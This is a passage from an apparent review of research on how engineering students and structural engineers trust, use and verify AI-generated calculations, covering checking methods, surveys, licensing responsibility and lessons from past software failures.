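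Skill could also lower trust, because a student who knows the subject catches more errors. But the Penn State study gives little reason to attribute its structural students' distrust to greater skill in analysis, because they scored no better than the other students on any of the Set 1 problems. Solnosky suggests that they may have paid less attention to work they thought they knew. They made fewer mathematical errors than the other group but more conceptual ones. They may have known more about steel design, however, which Set 1 did not test.

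Penn State's structural students had less to gain from the tool, and they often said that working by hand would have been faster. Suppose a hand calculation takes ten minutes and describing the problem to a chatbot takes two. A student who checks the chatbot's answer by doing the full hand calculation spends 12 minutes, so the tool slows her down even if it is always right. This could make students less interested in AI without making them think it less accurate, and a survey about using AI could fail to separate the two.

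Some tasks are easier to check than others. First-year students at Hartford pointed out that they could run and rerun code quickly but had to check wiring suggestions by hand, which was slow. In the mechanics of materials course, students found it hardest to check problems they had invented themselves and problems for which different methods gave different answers. Checking was easiest for the Charlotte students because they already had feedback on their work. Easy checking could raise students' trust in a tool by confirming its correct answers, or lower it by exposing more of its errors.

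The timing of the survey can also affect the result. In the programming course that Shah and colleagues studied, 40% of the students whose trust had risen after the lecture lost some trust during the longer project. A survey taken straight after a single exercise may therefore record a first impression that longer use would change.

### Missing comparison groups and improving tools

Adding a comparison group does not solve all these problems. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a statics course at Boston University with 196 students in three sections. One section saw nine short demonstrations of how to use AI and evaluate its answers, and the other two saw none. The study used data from the 105 students who consented.

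Students chose their sections to suit their timetables, and the lead researcher taught the section with the demonstrations. Any difference between sections could therefore come from the teacher, the class time or the students who enrolled. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and call their analysis descriptive. They also report that the survey before the course mistakenly asked students about the effect of demonstrations they had not yet seen, so the answers to that question were unusable. To separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the teacher, researchers would need many sections and would have to choose at random which ones get the demonstrations.

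Even a well-controlled result would describe only the tools that students used at the time. When Higgins and colleagues presented their Limerick study in October 2025, they showed how quickly those tools had changed. In June 2024, some could not solve basic problems. In March 2025, most still failed on moderately complicated ones, but by October some could solve them accurately. An opinion that a student formed in March could therefore have been out of date by October.

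Students are also less likely to see an error when the tool is more accurate. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, about 66% of students who try three problems will see at least one error. If it is right 97% of the time, as the best model was on the 2026 truss problems, only about 9% will, and the rest may decide that checking is unnecessary. With 20 problems each, about 46% would see an error, but few teachers would have time for that many.

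A teacher could avoid this by supplying the AI solutions, as Hodgkinson did, but in a known mix of correct and incorrect ones. Students would then see errors however accurate the latest tools were, though the teacher would also need to tell them how common such errors are in normal use. The teacher could also record which solutions each student accepted before seeing the answer key. None of the studies described here reports separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions, so they can show that students' opinions of AI changed, but not that students became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

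## The ability to check an answer, and whether people use it

Checking a chatbot's answer by repeating the whole calculation by hand, as students did in those exercises, takes longer than doing the calculation without the chatbot. Engineers who use AI to save time need quicker checks and need to know which errors each check can catch. Some of the most popular checks depend on the AI tool itself, so they don't count as verification.

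### What each check catches

Suppose the load on the floor beam doubles to 20 kilonewtons on every metre. The span is still 6 metres, and the supports still leave the ends free to turn. The AI tool makes its old mistake and divides by twelve, where the correct formula divides by eight. With *w* for the load per metre and *L* for the span, the two results in kilonewton-metres are

$$\frac{wL^2}{12} = \frac{20 \times 6^2}{12} = 60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{20 \times 6^2}{8} = 90$$

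The table lists the ways she could check the 60, roughly from weakest to strongest. Tracing comes last because it also catches errors that no calculation can reveal.

| Check | Independent of the tool? | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the AI's working | No | No, the arithmetic is right |
| Ask the AI again | No | Only by luck |
| Estimate the order of magnitude | Yes | No, 60 is a plausible size |
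| Check that the support forces balance the load | Yes | No, they are correct |
| Cut the beam at midspan and balance one half | Yes | Yes |
| Recalculate everything from the drawing | Yes | Yes |
| Trace the formula or code clause to its source | Yes | Yes, if she reads the conditions printed with it |

If she asks again, the model may use the same formula, because whatever led it to assume rigid supports could do so again. If the second answer is 90, she has two answers from one source and no good reason to prefer either. Another company's model would be somewhat more independent, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

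For a rough estimate, she might multiply the total load by the span and divide by 10, which gives 120 × 6 / 10 = 72. That would expose a unit error that gave 6 or 900, but 60 and 90 are both close enough to 72 to seem plausible.

Checking equilibrium may or may not reveal the error, depending on where she applies it. The whole beam carries 120 kilonewtons, so each support must push up with 60. (The wrong moment is also 60, by coincidence.) The AI gets these forces right, but they would be the same with rigid supports, so a hurried engineer might wrongly take them as a sign that the rest is right too.

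Cutting the beam at midspan does reveal the error. With the load doubled, the support force gives a moment of 180 kilonewton-metres and the load on that half takes away 90, so the beam has to resist the remaining 90 by bending. The AI's figure leaves 30 kilonewton-metres unbalanced, because a support that lets the beam turn can't supply a moment. To do this check, she has to know the type of support, and she must get that from the drawing rather than the AI's summary of it.

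A full recalculation tests every step only if the engineer starts from the drawing. If she copies the span, load and supports from the AI's working, she will also copy any mistakes in them.

Tracing a formula means finding it in a published source. Beam tables print *wL*²/12 beside a sketch of a beam with built-in ends, so she would see the mistake at once. Tracing matters even more for design codes. If the code requires her to multiply this load by 1.5 for safety, she must design for a moment of 135. The midspan cut would still confirm 90, because an equilibrium check can't detect a missing safety factor. For a safety-critical calculation, she therefore needs at least one check on the mechanics and another on the code.

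### How students at two universities decided to stop

Swenty and colleagues observed what students do when nobody tells them how to check an AI's answer. In autumn 2025, 194 students in seven classes at two universities solved structural problems by hand for extra credit. About a week later, without warning, they solved the same problems again using only an AI tool of their choice. They kept prompting until they thought the answer was correct, then reported what had convinced them.

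| Problem | Students | Correct by hand | Correct with AI | Average confidence in the AI's solution (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support forces | 125 | Less often than with AI | 95% for a simple cantilever, 63–78% for a harder beam | 3.2–3.3 |
| Centroid of a cross-section | 125 | Over 66% | Over 84% | 2.8–2.9 |
| Moment of inertia | 125 | 20–29% | Over 50% | 2.8–2.9 |
| Greatest shear force and bending moment | 69 | More often than with AI on four of eight parts | Mixed | 2.8–2.9 |
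| Concrete beam design | 22 | 61–83% | Nearly 90%, apart from one part at 9% | 3.2–3.3 |

The centroid is the centre of a cross-section's area, and the moment of inertia measures how well its shape resists bending. Students gave one confidence rating for the two together. The 9% figure was for the beam's effective depth, the distance from its compressed face to the steel that resists tension. Swenty and colleagues could not explain that result, though they suspect students made wrong assumptions.

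Students' confidence was only weakly related to the AI's accuracy. They were most confident about concrete design, where AI did well, and about support forces. They were less confident about shear and moment diagrams, where AI had trouble with the pictures. Students needed an average of 3.35 prompts for these diagrams, compared with 1.41 for concrete design. But the average confidence ratings for all the problems were within half a point of each other, near the middle of the scale.

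The reasons for stopping differed between younger and older students.

| What convinced them | Second-year students | Fourth-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or faith in the answer | 40% | 27% |
| Handwritten checks | Under 33% | 46% |
| Logic or judgement | Under 25% | 27% |

Some students also consulted other resources. The difference between the years may be an effect of experience, but there were only 22 fourth-year students. Their 27% is six people, and three more would have brought it level with the second-years' 40%. The two years also had different problems, which may account for some of the gap. A step of concrete design that follows the code line by line may be easier to check than a moment of inertia.

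Swenty and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that most students did not check the AI's output or use judgement to review it. Even among second-year students, trust or faith accounted for 40% of the reasons, and the rest named some kind of check, though these checks may have been weak and students may have exaggerated them.

The exercise also made checking unusually easy. Students had worked through every problem a week before, so a "handwritten check" could have been just looking up their old answer. An engineer who asks AI for a bending moment at work usually has no earlier solution to look up, so the 46% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. On the other hand, these were extra-credit questions with little at stake, which Swenty and colleagues suggest may have encouraged students to accept answers without checking them.

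### When the checker is less accurate than the tool

Students who stopped because of trust or faith in the AI were not necessarily making a mistake. Only 20% to 29% of students calculated the moment of inertia correctly by hand, while more than half got it right with AI. The paper reports only class totals, so we can't tell which students improved, but the gain must have come from students whose own answers were wrong. For them, deferring to the AI usually worked better than keeping their own answer.

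Some of the improvement may not have come from AI. Students saw the same questions twice, and in the week between they could have remembered a formula or learned a method in class. Swenty and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a comparison in which one group solves the problems by hand both times while another switches to AI. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from about a quarter to over a half came from the tool.

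Poor accuracy by hand also limits what a hand check can achieve. Suppose a student is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_{AI}$, that they err independently, and that two wrong answers never match. If their answers differ, the chance that the AI's is the right one is

$$\frac{p_{AI}\,(1-p_H)}{1-p_H\,p_{AI}}$$

If a student is right 25% of the time and an AI is right 50% of the time, the AI is right in about 43% of their disagreements, the student is right in 14%, and both are wrong in the other 43%. A student who always took the AI's answer would do badly, and one who always kept her own would do worse. If an engineer is right 90% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, the AI is right in 29% of their disagreements and the engineer in 64%.

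In both cases, a disagreement is a good reason to stop and look for the error. How strongly it counts against the AI's answer depends on who is checking. The issues that the students listed after comparing solutions included catching their own mistake, which is as useful as catching the AI's.

A check also needs to be independent of the AI's assumptions. If a student believes that all beams have rigid supports and the AI makes the same assumption, their matching answers of 60 will look like confirmation. The midspan cut would help him only if he first looked at the drawing and recognised the supports.

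### What students report about their checking

People who can check an answer may not do so. *Students’ Trust in AI and Their Verification Strategies* (2025) surveyed 132 students at Camilo José Cela University in Madrid, 86 of them in engineering. The researchers asked an open question about how the students usually checked that AI results were accurate, then sorted the replies, which mentioned 212 methods in all.

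| Method | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Internet search, with no academic source named | 35.4% |
| The same AI again, or another AI | 25.9% |
| Class exercises or assignments | 10.4% |
| Own knowledge | 9.9% |
| Class lessons, notes or the teacher | 9.4% |
| No verification | 4.3% |
| Academic databases | 3.3% |
| Other | 1.4% |

The paper counts 76.9% of these mentions as inadequate, including the 1.4% that fitted no category. It sometimes presents that figure as a share of the students, but many students named more than one method. A student who searched the internet for a casual question and used class notes for an exercise would add one adequate and one inadequate mention.

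The researchers did not test whether any method caught errors, so the label "inadequate" is also a judgement about sources. An internet search that found a beam table would expose the 60 in the floor-beam example. The paper counts personal knowledge as inadequate, but an engineer who cuts the beam at midspan is relying on personal knowledge. The label is easiest to defend for the quarter of mentions that relied on AI to check AI. One student wrote, "I ask the AI for the same information several times."

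Students' answers changed when the survey suggested a way of checking. In the open question, comparisons with class exercises or lessons made up only about 20% of mentions. On the next page, 84.9% of students said they frequently or very frequently checked that an AI solution to an exercise matched the methods taught in class. Hardly anyone had mentioned academic databases in the open question, but 62.9% said they often asked the AI for its references and consulted them.

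The researchers explain the gap by noting that the open question covered all uses of AI, including personal ones, while the later question was about exercises. That may account for part of it. Students may also have recognised the responsible answer when they saw it listed. The researchers foresaw this and put the open question first, so that students would not see a list of methods and claim ones they rarely used.

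Students were confident that they could catch errors if they checked. About 61% said they could frequently or very frequently detect inadequate guidance from Microsoft Copilot, which the university provided, and nobody chose "never". However, 56.1% of the students did not use Copilot, so many were rating their skill with a tool they didn't use. They also had little evidence that they had missed errors, since 72.7% said that teachers had rarely or never found faults in their AI-assisted projects. The teachers may have missed errors too, so students can't treat this as proof that they checked carefully.

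### Using a tool without trusting it

Some people rely on AI even though they doubt it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for over an hour each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering topics, such as how a diode works. Some explanations contained planted errors. The researchers first hid whether a human or AI wrote each explanation, then labelled the sources correctly in one round and swapped the labels in another.

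The students said teaching assistants were more trustworthy than AI but avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They expected AI to invent facts and make mathematical errors, yet used it often because it was private and always available. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning.

Pal and colleagues argue that judgements of competence drive trust, while access and embarrassment drive reliance, so the two may operate independently. Eight interviews can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. The study also relied on what students said they preferred and did, and didn't measure how often they accepted correct and incorrect explanations in their own work. The two influences can't be wholly independent, because a student who thought AI was always wrong would have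 little reason to ask it anything, even late at night.

The same pattern appears faintly in the two-university study. Even among students who had used AI for technical work in their courses, a third mentioned concerns about its accuracy.

For an engineer, the reluctance to ask people matters because a colleague is one of the best independent checks. A graduate who would once have taken a bending moment calculation to a senior engineer may now take it to a chatbot, so the one person who might have asked about the supports never sees it. A survey that measured only her trust would miss this change, because she might still trust the senior engineer more.

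### Confidence in the tool and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, looked at the same gap across many kinds of office work. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of these examples. For each task, they also rated their confidence that the AI could do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the result.

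The researchers used a regression to estimate how each rating relates to the odds of critical thinking, meaning the chance that someone reported it divided by the chance that they did not. The percentages here come from converting the regression's coefficients.

| One more point of confidence, on a five-point scale | Coefficient | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | About −50% |
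| In one's own ability to do it without AI | +0.26 | About +30% |
| In one's own ability to evaluate the result | +0.31 | About +36% |

A person with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task would have about a 43% chance if she were one point more confident in the AI and otherwise the same. People who were more confident in themselves were more likely to think critically, which suggests that people check more when they think they can. Of the 319 participants, 58 described obstacles to inspecting AI answers, such as not knowing the subject well enough.

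The survey measured general trust in AI separately and found no detectable link between it and critical thinking once the analysis accounted for respondents' confidence in the AI for the particular task. An engineering firm that wants to know where its staff are likely to skip checks should therefore ask how much they trust AI with specific tasks, such as calculating beam moments or wind loads, because their answers about AI in general may not show this.

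Less thinking was not always a mistake. People may be most confident in AI on easy tasks, where it seldom fails and little depends on the result, and that confidence could be well calibrated. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI was right, and they say their analysis doesn't establish causes. Besides verification, "critical thinking" included setting goals, rewording prompts and adjusting the tone of an email. Among the activities closest to verification, 114 people described comparing answers with other sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described opening the sources the AI had cited.

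The self-confidence result also depends on people's opinions of their own skill, which may be wrong, and the Madrid students were confident too. An engineer who overrates her knowledge of statics might check more often and still miss the error, or replace a correct answer of 90 with her own wrong one.

### Why the same skill can raise use and lower trust

The ability to check an answer quickly is a good reason to use AI more. Take the earlier figures of ten minutes for a hand calculation and two for describing the problem to a chatbot. If the engineer can cut the beam at midspan in one minute, and that catches every error, she needs only three minutes for a correct answer. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, she has to do the full calculation for one answer in five, which brings the average to

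$$2 + 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5 \text{ minutes}$$

An engineer who can quickly check the answers saves half her time with a tool she knows is wrong 20% of the time. A colleague who can't must either recalculate everything, which brings the total to 12 minutes, or accept the errors.

An engineer who can check the tool's answers also notices more of its failures. She should therefore trust it less than a colleague who misses most of them, yet she has better reason to use it because she can check its answers. She could score lower than her colleague in a survey of trust but higher in a record of use, and the two results would not contradict each other.

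Skill can also reduce how often engineers use AI. If an engineer can do a whole calculation by hand in three minutes, and using the chatbot takes her 3.6 minutes on average, she may as well do it by hand. Her decision would look like distrust to anyone who counted only how often she used AI.

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, studied 14 master's students at the University of Porto who had a quick, independent way to check their answers. The students wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification. Each student solved one problem with ChatGPT and another without it, and had the verifier for both.

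Average grades were 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. (The paper gives the gain as 5.04 points, but the averages differ by 8.03, which is also the midpoint of its confidence interval.) Even so, seven students said they trusted ChatGPT's responses and seven said they did not. Two of those who trusted it said this was because they could verify its suggestions with Dafny. Four of those who distrusted it cited invalid code they had had to correct.

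Trust did not closely match results either. One student scored zero without ChatGPT and 19 with it, and still distrusted it. Another received a correct solution, failed to recognise it and told ChatGPT to revise it. A third, who was tired, said he trusted ChatGPT strongly because it had fixed his mistakes immediately. These are anecdotes from a few students, but they show that people with the same verifier can use it and interpret its results very differently.

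The verifier checks whether a program matches its specification, but not whether the specification describes what the user wanted. When students wrote both with ChatGPT's help, they scored 2.92 points lower on the specification than on the program. Similarly, a structural solver can't detect that its input describes the wrong supports.

### Time, effort and responsibility

Whether a check is worth making depends on what it costs and what it could prevent. If the tool is right with probability $p$, the check catches a share $q$ of its errors, and an uncaught error costs $L$, then a check that costs $C$ pays for itself when

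$$C < (1-p)\,q\,L$$

Suppose a tool is right 97% of the time and a check catches 90% of its errors. If an uncaught error would lead to 40 hours of redesign, the check is worth doing if it takes less than about 65 minutes. A one-minute cut at midspan and a half-hour recalculation are both well within that limit. If the same tool drafts an email in which an error would take ten minutes to fix, the limit falls to about 16 seconds. In a safety-critical calculation, the loss $L$ includes an injury or a death, which nobody can sensibly convert into minutes, and the case for checking is much stronger.

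The reasons workers gave Lee and colleagues broadly fit this rule. Of the 319 workers, 116 said they thought critically because a bad outcome was possible, while 55 said they hadn't done so because a task was trivial, and 44 because they lacked time. In just over half of the ratings, people said evaluating work took less effort with AI than without it, and in about 16% they said it took more. Some of the saving may be real, as when people can see whether a program runs, but some may come from evaluating less. The researchers warn that people sometimes confused an easier task with easier critical thinking.

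But the rule depends on the tool's true accuracy, which an engineer can only estimate. If she never checks, her estimate will be close to 100%, and even a one-minute check will seem a waste of time. A pilot monitoring an autopilot that rarely fails has the same problem. An engineer can keep her estimate realistic without spending much time by checking a random sample of answers, including some that look right. Checking one answer in ten, at five minutes each, takes 50 minutes per hundred answers.

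The person who spends time checking an answer may also not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. A sales representative told Lee and colleagues that he had a daily quota to meet and little time to think about the AI's output. Someone who wrote marketing pages left verification to another part of the team. A pharmacist double-checked her professional documents because mistakes in them could get her suspended. These are only three people, but only the pharmacist, who expected to answer personally for an error, described double-checking.

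Sharing responsibility can therefore make a check weaker than it appears. Suppose a designer and a reviewer each catch 80% of errors, independently. Together they miss 4%. If the designer stops checking because the reviewer will do it, they miss 20%, five times as many. If the reviewer also stops checking, assuming that the designer has done it, every error reaches the drawings, although the procedure still lists two checks.

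A compulsory step does not guarantee that anyone examines the answer, and a click on "approve" does not show whether the person has read it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system for literature reviews that stops at set points until the researcher approves its output. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. These were stated intentions about research summaries rather than observed decisions about calculations, and some participants may have thought that the compulsory steps already provided enough checking.

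An engineering office can require more than a click to approve an AI's calculation. If its procedure has the designer write the moment from a midspan cut beside the AI's figure, she has to calculate that moment before she can sign. If she gets 90 and the AI gave 60, the reviewer can see that the two don't match.

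## Practising structural and civil engineers

A practising engineer who accepts a wrong bending moment may be legally responsible if a floor fails, whereas a student only loses marks. The engineer's years of experience might also help her notice the mistake. Either difference could make her slower to accept an AI tool's answer. The effect of legal responsibility is easier to describe, because it obliges her to check even the results of a tool she trusts. There is much less evidence on the effect of experience.

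### What an engineer certifies with a seal

State boards license engineers in the United States. A licensed engineer signs drawings and calculations and stamps them with her name and licence number to certify that she was in "responsible charge" of the work. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), training material from North Carolina's transportation department, summarises that state's rule. The engineer must have direct control over the work and full professional knowledge of it. She must examine it as it develops, have the authority to change or reject it, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

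Suppose an engineer has checked a tool's last 500 beam calculations and found them all correct. It now returns 45 kilonewton-metres for a floor beam, and she rightly believes it. Before she seals the calculation, she still has to know why it treats the supports as free to rotate, which loads it includes and which code it follows. She can't learn these things from the tool's record, so she has to go through the calculation. An engineer may therefore check every result from a tool she trusts completely, and researchers would be wrong to interpret her checks as distrust.

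The duty doesn't guarantee that engineers verify the result, though. An engineer could read the AI's working, feel able to explain each line, and seal a calculation that gives a moment of 30 without noticing that it assumes the wrong supports.

Licensing boards hold engineers responsible for work done with AI, as they do for work done with other software. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors allows licensees to use AI if they oversee and review its work, and holds them responsible for whatever they seal. Under guidelines that the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved in July 2025, engineers remain fully responsible however much AI helped, and must keep records of calculations, inputs and outputs to show that they were in charge. Some of this guidance is not legally binding. In January 2026 the Idaho board sent its licensees a national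 position statement on AI, but noted in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) that the state had not adopted it as a rule.

The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) shows how people around the profession understand this duty. The institute belongs to the American Council of Engineering Companies, a trade association of engineering firms. It interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, software vendors, lawyers, insurers and licensing officials. They agreed that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. Licensing officials said that the engineer must be involved throughout, not just review the finished drawings, and must know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently. Lawyers and insurers said that relying on a wrong AI answer without a proper review creates liability.

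Responsibility could also lead engineers to use AI. The institute expects that, as AI use spreads, engineers may have to explain why they did not use an AI-assisted review that might have caught an error. Public clients mostly didn't mind whether a firm used AI, and one said, "I care whether the answer is right."

The institute chose its interviewees for their experience with AI adoption, and warns that their agreement does not measure opinion across the profession. The interviewees also said more about what engineers should do than about what they actually do. In many offices, a junior engineer prepares the calculation and a senior engineer seals it. If the junior takes a moment value from a chatbot without mentioning it, the senior engineer, who has the legal duty, doesn't know there is an AI answer to check.

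### What engineers say about trusting AI

The most direct figures on engineers' trust come from a survey by Omni Calculator, a company that publishes online calculators, reported in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026). The survey ran online from 20 January to 12 February 2026 and reached 403 people in the United States who described themselves as engineers or engineering students. Of these, 347 used AI in their work or studies.

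| Question | Answer | Share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust AI results? | Only with verification | 88.8% |
| | Without hesitation | 5.8% |
| | Not at all | 5.5% |
| How do you verify them? | Quick hand calculation | 52.4% |
| | Manual or textbook | 29.4% |
| | Accept them if the reasoning and steps look correct | 13.8% |
| What do you try first for a technical maths problem? | AI tool | 40.9% |
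| | Engineering calculator or manual | 39.8% |
| | Own script | 13.5% |

The first question combines a belief with an action. An engineer who thinks AI is right 99% of the time but has to seal her work could choose "only with verification", and so could one who thinks it is right half the time. The 88.8% result therefore shows that most respondents consider checking necessary, but it is weak evidence of how accurate they think AI is.

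Some respondents also count reading the AI's working as verification, which is a weak check. About 48 people said they accept a result if the reasoning looks correct, but only about 20 said they trust AI without hesitation and 19 said they don't trust it at all. Even if all 39 were among the 48, the group must also include at least nine people who said they trust AI "only with verification". If none of the 19 who distrust AI were in the group, it must include at least 28.

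In *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), Omni Calculator overstates the results of its survey, which had a reported sample of 402. The company writes that 89% trust results only after checking them by hand, but only 52% named a hand calculation as their method. The report ends with links to the company's own calculators, including one for beam deflection. Omni Calculator benefits from visits to them, so it has a commercial interest in the message that engineers should check AI with other tools.

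Nobody observed the respondents at work, and some may have reported doing a quick hand calculation because careful engineers are expected to do one. The sample also mixes students with professionals, and neither account reports how many there were of each or how many held a licence. Coding was the most common use of AI, named by 232 people, compared with 199 for calculations and problem solving, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of code when they answered the question about trust.

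The published results do not break trust down by years of experience. Omni Calculator compares generations only on their views of AI's future, reporting that 59% of Gen Z users are optimistic. Trust figures by generation would still be a poor guide to the effect of experience, because a 25-year-old respondent could be a student or an engineer with three years of practice.

Surveys by the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) cover a more relevant group but contain less about trust. In an earlier survey, almost 30% of respondents used AI weekly or daily, and about 67% were interested in adopting it if they had the right tools and training. Transparency was a key concern for 85%, and only about 26% worked for organisations with a formal AI policy. NCSEA's announcement doesn't give the survey date or number of respondents. The 30% can't be compared directly with Omni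 Calculator's 86%, which counts anyone who uses AI at all.

NCSEA followed this with a report, *The Future of Structural Engineering 2026*, based on a survey and discussions. One firm leader said that average AI built into tools that engineers already use, such as the drawing program Revit, is more useful than advanced AI that is hard to adopt. If many firms choose tools this way, their engineers will rely on the AI that is most convenient, and may not use the most trusted or most accurate tool.

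### Early-career engineers and their seniors

In *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes studied 17 US civil engineers with up to ten years of experience, using interviews, open-ended surveys and journals. Some of their workplaces had private AI models and encouraged staff to use them, while others had blocked public chatbots on company devices. All the engineers saw AI as a tool that could not replace them. One connected this with the engineer's seal, saying that the engineer still has to "stroke the pen" and answer for whether the project is safe.

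Two comments show why acceptance of AI can be low even among engineers who use computers all day. One engineer was wary of AI's accuracy and found that reviewing its work took as long as doing the work, so they preferred to work without it. Another said their employer discouraged AI because people tend to accept its output without double-checking.

The 17 engineers were already taking part in related research, and Volpe and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The study also included no older engineers for comparison. The engineers' caution could come from their training, their employers' rules or early experience with weaker tools, and the study can't separate these from the effect of being new to the profession.

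Feili, Rajabi Shabankareh and colleagues (2026), in *Typology of civil engineers' mental model about artificial intelligence*, asked more senior engineers directly whether training and experience matter. Eleven engineers, apparently all in Iran and with 10 to 24 years of experience, sorted 31 statements about AI by how far they agreed with them. The researchers then used Q methodology to group engineers who had sorted the statements similarly, and found three mindsets. The scores below show how strongly each group agreed (positive) or disagreed (negative) with a statement, relative to the other statements.

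| Mindset | People | Years of experience | View of training and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned-hopeful | 6 | 10 to 21 | Not among its strongest opinions |
| Black-box | 3 | 10 to 17 | Agreed that working with AI and successful projects make engineers more positive (+1.14) |
| Result-oriented | 2 | 12 and 24 | Disagreed that attitudes depend heavily on training and experience (−2.31) |

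The concerned-hopeful engineers cared most about simple interfaces, clear statements of uncertainty and the risk that heavy reliance on AI would weaken their judgement. The black-box group agreed most strongly that complex algorithms make AI opaque. The result-oriented pair valued AI for analysing large datasets and saving time and money, and rejected the statement about training and experience more strongly than any other.

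Years of practice don't separate the mindsets. Each of the two larger groups included someone with ten years, and the result-oriented pair had 12 and 24. But with groups this small, a real difference could be missed. Feili and colleagues cite a guideline of four to six people for each viewpoint, which only the first group meets. One of that group's six members fitted the other two mindsets almost as well. All 11 engineers had also done research or written articles about AI, so they are hardly typical of the profession.

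The statements measure what participants think shapes engineers' attitudes, which may differ from what actually does. The pair's strong disagreement is therefore the opinion of two people and doesn't show that training has no effect. One statement would have been especially useful here, but its wording is uncertain because the paper's list has "intelligent engineers" viewing AI as unreliable, while its discussion of the results has "experienced engineers". The first two groups both rejected this statement.

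The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees also thought that early-career engineers need to develop the judgement to question AI answers, while experienced engineers more often need to learn how to fit AI into established practice. If so, which is plausible, juniors who can't judge the answers would risk relying on AI too much, while seniors who know the subject but not the tool would risk relying on it too little.

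### What failures of ordinary software taught engineers

Engineers had reasons to check computer results long before chatbots. The best-known case is Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform. Its concrete base sank in a fjord near Stavanger in August 1991 while its builders were lowering it into the water for a test. Nobody died, but the base was a total loss. Investigators traced the failure to a wall in one of the base's cells. The designers' finite element model had divided such walls too coarsely and underestimated the shear forces in them by almost half. The reinforcement where the walls met was also inadequate.

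An engineer can check a result like this by hand, without repeating the computer analysis. If water presses evenly on a strip of wall between two similar supports, each support has to resist half the total force, however finely the program divides the wall. Engineers checked one another's designs before computers existed, but Sleipner became a standard teaching example of why they need to check a computer's answer with a simpler calculation.

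More recent cases come from CROSS, or Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, a confidential scheme in which building professionals report safety problems. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, describes a house in which a concrete slab had to carry walls that did not line up with those below. To save time, the designers modelled the masonry walls as thin concrete ones. The software treated these as stiff beams that helped to hold up the slab, so it underestimated the reinforcement the slab needed. The builders put in less than half the required amount, the slab cracked, and the owners had to have it strengthened. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation or an independent review.

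Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* describes another case, in which a designer without engineering qualifications produced more than 40 pages of computer output for garden retaining walls 1.2 metres high. A chartered engineer checked the output and found that the designer had miscalculated the bending moment, had not shown that the walls were in equilibrium, and had designed walls that could overturn. Output that long could easily have impressed a client, much as a chatbot's fluent explanation might.

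Some errors are in the software's data. CROSS (2026) published a report about analysis software that had incorrect properties for a steel section. An engineer who copied those properties into a hand calculation would repeat the error, and would have to look the section up in a published table to find it.

These cases all involve ordinary software. *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026), a selection by the Institution of Civil Engineers, includes two software cases and none about AI. The absence of AI cases is weak evidence that AI calculations are safe, because reporting is voluntary, problems can take years to appear, and someone who finds a wrong number in a drawing may not be able to tell that it came from a chatbot.

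In the American Society of Civil Engineers' article *Artificial intelligence supervision needed to reap technology's benefits* (2024), experts say that users must expect errors from AI instead of taking its results at face value as they do with traditional software. The CROSS reports suggest that taking traditional software at face value was already a mistake. But the two differ in how errors repeat. In one of the ICE's examples, a building control officer kept seeing the same calculation error, caused by a flaw in the design software. A flaw like that can be found once and corrected for everyone, whereas a language model may make a mistake in one answer and not in the next.

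The Institution of Structural Engineers adapts the habit of independent checking to language models, telling engineers to treat a model as an inexperienced junior and to review its calculations as they would a graduate's. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since an unsure graduate will often ask for help, which the Institution notes a language model seldom does.

The Institution also strongly discourages engineers from using a language model as the independent checker. Designers may use one to look for omissions in their own reasoning, but once they issue the work for review, a qualified person must check it. For the more demanding categories of check on British road and bridge projects, the designers should record which model they used, and the checker should avoid any tool built on the same one. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses.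 This advice rests on professional reasoning, not on trials of AI checkers, and some AI checkers may now find errors that a tired reviewer would miss.

### Whether juniors will still learn to check

All these safeguards depend on someone in the office being able to recognise a wrong answer. Engineers have traditionally gained that ability by doing the routine calculations that AI tools can now do for them. A public client told the ACEC Research Institute that the greatest long-term risk is professionals losing the expertise needed to identify inaccuracies.

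*AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (Prevatt, 2026) makes the fullest case for this worry. Prevatt, a professor at the University of Florida, argues that engineers develop judgement by working on problems from design through construction and then living with the consequences. If firms divide the work into small tasks and hand many of them to software, young engineers see only fragments. The firm's performance looks adequate because it still has its drawings and calculations, but its engineers' understanding declines in a way nobody would notice on a single project.

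A hypothetical example shows how the decline could stay hidden. Suppose an AI tool makes 30 errors in 1,000 calculations. A junior engineer and then a senior engineer review each result, and the senior engineer catches 90% of the errors that reach her.

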